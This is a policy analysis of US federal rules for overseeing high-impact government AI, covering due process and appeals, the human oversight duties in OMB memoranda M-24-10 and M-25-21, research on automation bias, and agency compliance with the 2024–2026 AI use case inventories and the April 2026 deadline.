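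The most general protection is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must have a hearing before the government ends their benefits. But *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) allowed the government to stop disability payments before a full hearing, provided that one was available later. In *Mathews*, the Court weighed the importance of the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards and the cost to the government.

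Under this test, evidence that an AI model often makes mistakes would strengthen the case for more safeguards. But due process protects property only where a person has a legitimate claim of entitlement to it. Someone who already receives a benefit usually has a stronger claim than someone applying for a loan that the agency has discretion to refuse.

Congress has also created appeals for particular programmes. If the Social Security Administration refuses someone disability benefits, that person can ask it to reconsider, then request a hearing before an administrative law judge, and eventually go to court. In 1994 Congress established the National Appeals Division of the Department of Agriculture to hear appeals against the department's decisions, including refusals of rural housing loans. These procedures apply whether or not the agency used AI. An agency can also use them to meet its duty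 under M-25-21, in which case the memorandum may add little to what the applicant already had.

Congress added rules for computer matching to the Privacy Act in 1988. They apply when a federal agency electronically compares its records with those of another federal agency or a state to check whether people qualify for benefits, among other purposes. The agency generally cannot reduce or stop a benefit, or issue a final denial, because of a match until it has independently verified the information. It must also tell the person what it found and allow time to contest the findings, usually 30 days unless the programme has its own period. An agency's data integrity board can waive independent verification for limited kinds of information. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents.

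The matching rules also cover simple software that falls outside OMB's definition of AI. Before refusing the applicant because their name appeared in another agency's records of unpaid federal debts, the home loan agency would normally have to verify the debt and let the applicant respond. If the agency relied only on a model's prediction from the application form, the rules would not apply.

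## Oversight by agency staff and the compliance record

An appeal can correct a decision only if the person affected notices a problem and complains. Other minimum practices require agency staff to look for problems themselves.

### What staff must do

| Duty | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Identify the decisions and actions that the AI may not take without additional human oversight | Ensure oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
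| Fail-safe | Provide one where immediate human intervention is not practicable | Provide one when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices |
| Training | Train operators periodically on the specific system, and combat automation bias | Train operators periodically on the specific system |
| Review of the system | Review it at least yearly and after significant changes, with new real-world tests | Review it periodically, "where feasible" |

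The change to the first duty matters most. Under M-24-10, an agency with fraud detection software had to work out which steps needed a person. It might have decided that the software could flag a claim but could not stop a payment until an official had looked at the file. M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to do this. An agency can still set the same limit, but it could also decide that occasional spot checks are "suitable".

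A fail-safe limits the damage when the AI goes wrong. Both memoranda give the example of a safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm and so cannot wait for a person's approval. M-24-10 required a fail-safe when nobody could intervene in time. M-25-21 extends the requirement to high-impact AI generally, but excuses an agency if a fail-safe is impracticable or does not fit its existing practices.

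Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Unlike M-24-10, M-25-21 does not mention automation bias, but it still requires agencies to train operators to interpret the AI's output and manage the risks. A good course would probably cover the bias anyway.

M-24-10 required the yearly review to involve an internal authority with no direct part in developing or operating the system. M-25-21 requires an independent reviewer only for the impact assessment, which an agency completes before deployment and updates periodically. The assessment must include a schedule for reassessing the system, but the agency chooses the interval. The official who accepts the risk must also sign the assessment, which makes clear who is responsible.

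Neither memorandum limits how many cases an official may handle in a day or requires agencies to record how often staff overrule the AI. Without such a record, it is hard to tell an official who checks every case from one who approves every AI decision without checking.

### Do people catch the errors?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and concluded that they depend on oversight that the evidence suggests people do badly. People often defer to automated advice and are poor at judging when to overrule it. Green argues that such policies can do harm because the presence of a human makes the tool look safe. An agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm on the ground that a person makes the final decision, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would instead require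 agencies to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then have a say before the agency could use it.

This criticism only partly applies to the two memoranda, because they also require testing, impact assessments and monitoring. It applies more strongly to OPM's advice on hiring, under which an official's own review can take a screening tool out of the high-impact category and so replace the other safeguards.

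In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job applicants with comparable résumés, across 1,526 scenarios and 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with advice from a simulated AI that had no racial preference, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Federal hiring staff have legal duties and might be more careful than participants in an experiment, but the size of the shift is still worrying.

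Training may not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with help from a language model. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half received sound advice throughout, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. No group worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice in those three cases.

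The best evidence that human reviewers can catch an AI tool's errors comes from a study of government staff at work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child welfare hotline where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault made the tool display the wrong score in some cases. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

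These results are compatible. The hotline staff had other information about the family that could make a wrong score look odd. The participants in the hiring experiment were choosing between similar résumés, and nothing in the files contradicted the AI. Reviewers with their own evidence and the authority to disagree can therefore catch many mistakes in individual cases. They are much less likely to notice a bias that tips close decisions, because it becomes visible only when someone compares results across many people. M-24-10 required agencies to test for significant differences in performance between demographic groups. M-25-21 has a more general requirement to monitor for adverse impacts that may violate civil rights law.

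### The 2024 and 2025 inventories

The AI use case inventories are the main public evidence on compliance. Agencies write their own entries, so the inventories don't show how well the reported safeguards work.

The final inventory for 2024 listed 2,133 AI uses at 41 agencies, according to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 351 of them, or 16.5%, were classed as rights-impacting or safety-impacting.

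Many of those uses probably did not have to meet the deadline of 1 December 2024. *Federal AI use cases double in 2024 new report shows*, an unsigned article that credits FedScoop, reports that OMB had granted 206 one-year extensions when the count was 1,757 uses. *AI in Action*, a summary on the federal Chief Information Officers Council's website, estimated that about 13% of uses could affect rights or safety. If both figures are right and describe the same early count, roughly 230 uses were covered and OMB had granted extensions for 206 of them.

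The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses, 69% more than the year before. Part of the increase comes from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began including research and development projects, its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the increase would have been about 50%.

Agencies classed 445 of the 2025 uses as high-impact, more than the 351 covered uses in 2024, but their share of all uses fell to 12.3%. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those that agencies had classed as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their special status. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not a principal basis for a decision. Agencies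 also listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but determined were not.

The share of high-impact uses varies widely between agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported 447 uses, the most of any agency, but classed only two as high-impact. That is under 1%, which FedScoop compared with 23% at the Department of Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs. Some of the difference makes sense because Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system, while HHS mostly funds and regulates care. But Brookings counted 89 HHS uses that support health and medical services, so two still seems low. HealthLeaders also noted that the HHS data left questions about monitoring, appeals and public feedback unanswered.

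Homeland Security classed 55 of its 238 AI uses as high-impact. One is Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph a person and check their identity against a database. A mistaken match could have serious consequences before any appeal, so the checks agents make at the time matter a great deal.

For each high-impact use, the inventory also has fields for the safeguards. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of OMB's data, gives these totals for the 445 uses:

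| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |

A blank entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, and some of these systems were not yet in operation. Veterans Affairs, which accounts for 215 of the 445 uses, also added information to its inventory later. But even if Veterans Affairs had originally left all 215 of its appeal fields blank, other agencies would still have left at least 102 of their 230 blank. Brookings looked only at high-impact systems already in operation and found that more than 85% lacked some required information.

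Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had given more detail in 2024 about how it protected veterans. She accepted that the department might still be taking the same care, but said the missing information made her less confident in it.

The inventories also omit some systems altogether. The Internal Revenue Service had 126 active AI uses in June 2025 and had not publicly reported 65 of them, according to *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

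### The deadline of 3 April 2026

FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the most detailed account of what happened when the minimum practices in M-25-21 fell due.

Some agencies did withdraw tools:

- **Veterans Affairs** retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. It filled in the compliance fields for the 90 that remained in operation.
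- **Labor** said that it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the standards. FedScoop's article does not name any.
- **NASA** said that it had removed uses that did not meet the requirements.
- **State** retired one of its three high-impact uses, which had been in a pilot. A spokesperson nevertheless said that the department had not decommissioned any AI uses.

The comply-or-stop rule therefore seems to have had some effect. But agencies also drop projects for reasons such as cost or poor results, so it is less clear how many of these tools they withdrew because of the rule.

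Other agencies changed the classification instead. The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from its two deployed high-impact uses, which were both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records management system. These changes may well be correct, because general office software often has little to do with decisions about people's rights or safety. But they exempted these uses from the minimum practices just as the deadline arrived.

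Several agencies kept using high-impact AI despite gaps in the safeguards they reported. NASA said that its one remaining high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed no completed independent review. The State Department reported no information about an appeal process for its two remaining uses. The Environmental Protection Agency had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact system. M-25-21 required agencies to stop using any high-impact system that still did not meet the requirements, unless a waiver or the pilot exemption applied.

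Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice and Homeland Security had neither posted an updated inventory nor replied to FedScoop. Justice and Homeland Security together account for 169 high-impact uses, well over a third of the total. The departments may have completed the work without publishing it. Homeland Security had been operating under a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

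Agencies made little use of waivers. FedScoop described the Department of Energy as one of the only agencies with a waiver in use. The waiver exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the inventory classed the tool as not high-impact, which meant it needed no waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach. For now, agencies appear to avoid the practices more often by changing a tool's classification.

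An agency can also miss a high-impact use because it never properly looks for one. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026 and listed no high-impact uses. Officials told GAO that they could not determine why the agency had not published one earlier, citing staff turnover and a lack of documentation.

Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the SBA's inspector general found in September that the agency still had no process for identifying high-impact AI uses. The inspector general pointed to an unlisted pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic relief loans. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, although it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, with good reason, because M-25-21 lists both fraud detection and federal loans among the presumed high-impact purposes. The pilot exemption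 might have excused the agency from the minimum practices, but only if its Chief AI Officer had certified the pilot. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create a process for identifying high-impact uses.

### Who will do the checking?

Oversight needs specialists who can test a system and ordinary staff with time to check its output, and both are in short supply. Brookings counted 318 federal job listings that asked for AI skills in 2024. Between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026, it counted only 160 full-time listings that explicitly required AI expertise. Many of the specialists hired under President Biden were still on probation when the Trump administration began to cut the workforce, which made them easier to dismiss.

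The Department of Defense is also short of oversight staff. By February 2026, its office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The department had reported 378 AI uses by then, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and report back to staff, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the network.

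Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping humans in the loop at the same event. He compared deploying AI to giving a gun to a child, saying that whoever does so is still responsible for the consequences. Both men were giving their own views, not agency policy.

Rojas's approach could work well for routine IT tasks, where the main danger is that an AI agent reaches data or systems it should not. It would do less for someone whose loan application a model wrongly rejects, because the model can make that mistake while staying within its permissions, and a person would still have to check the decision. M-25-21 makes no general exception for agencies that are short of staff, so an agency that cannot provide suitable oversight for a high-impact system must get a waiver or stop using the system.
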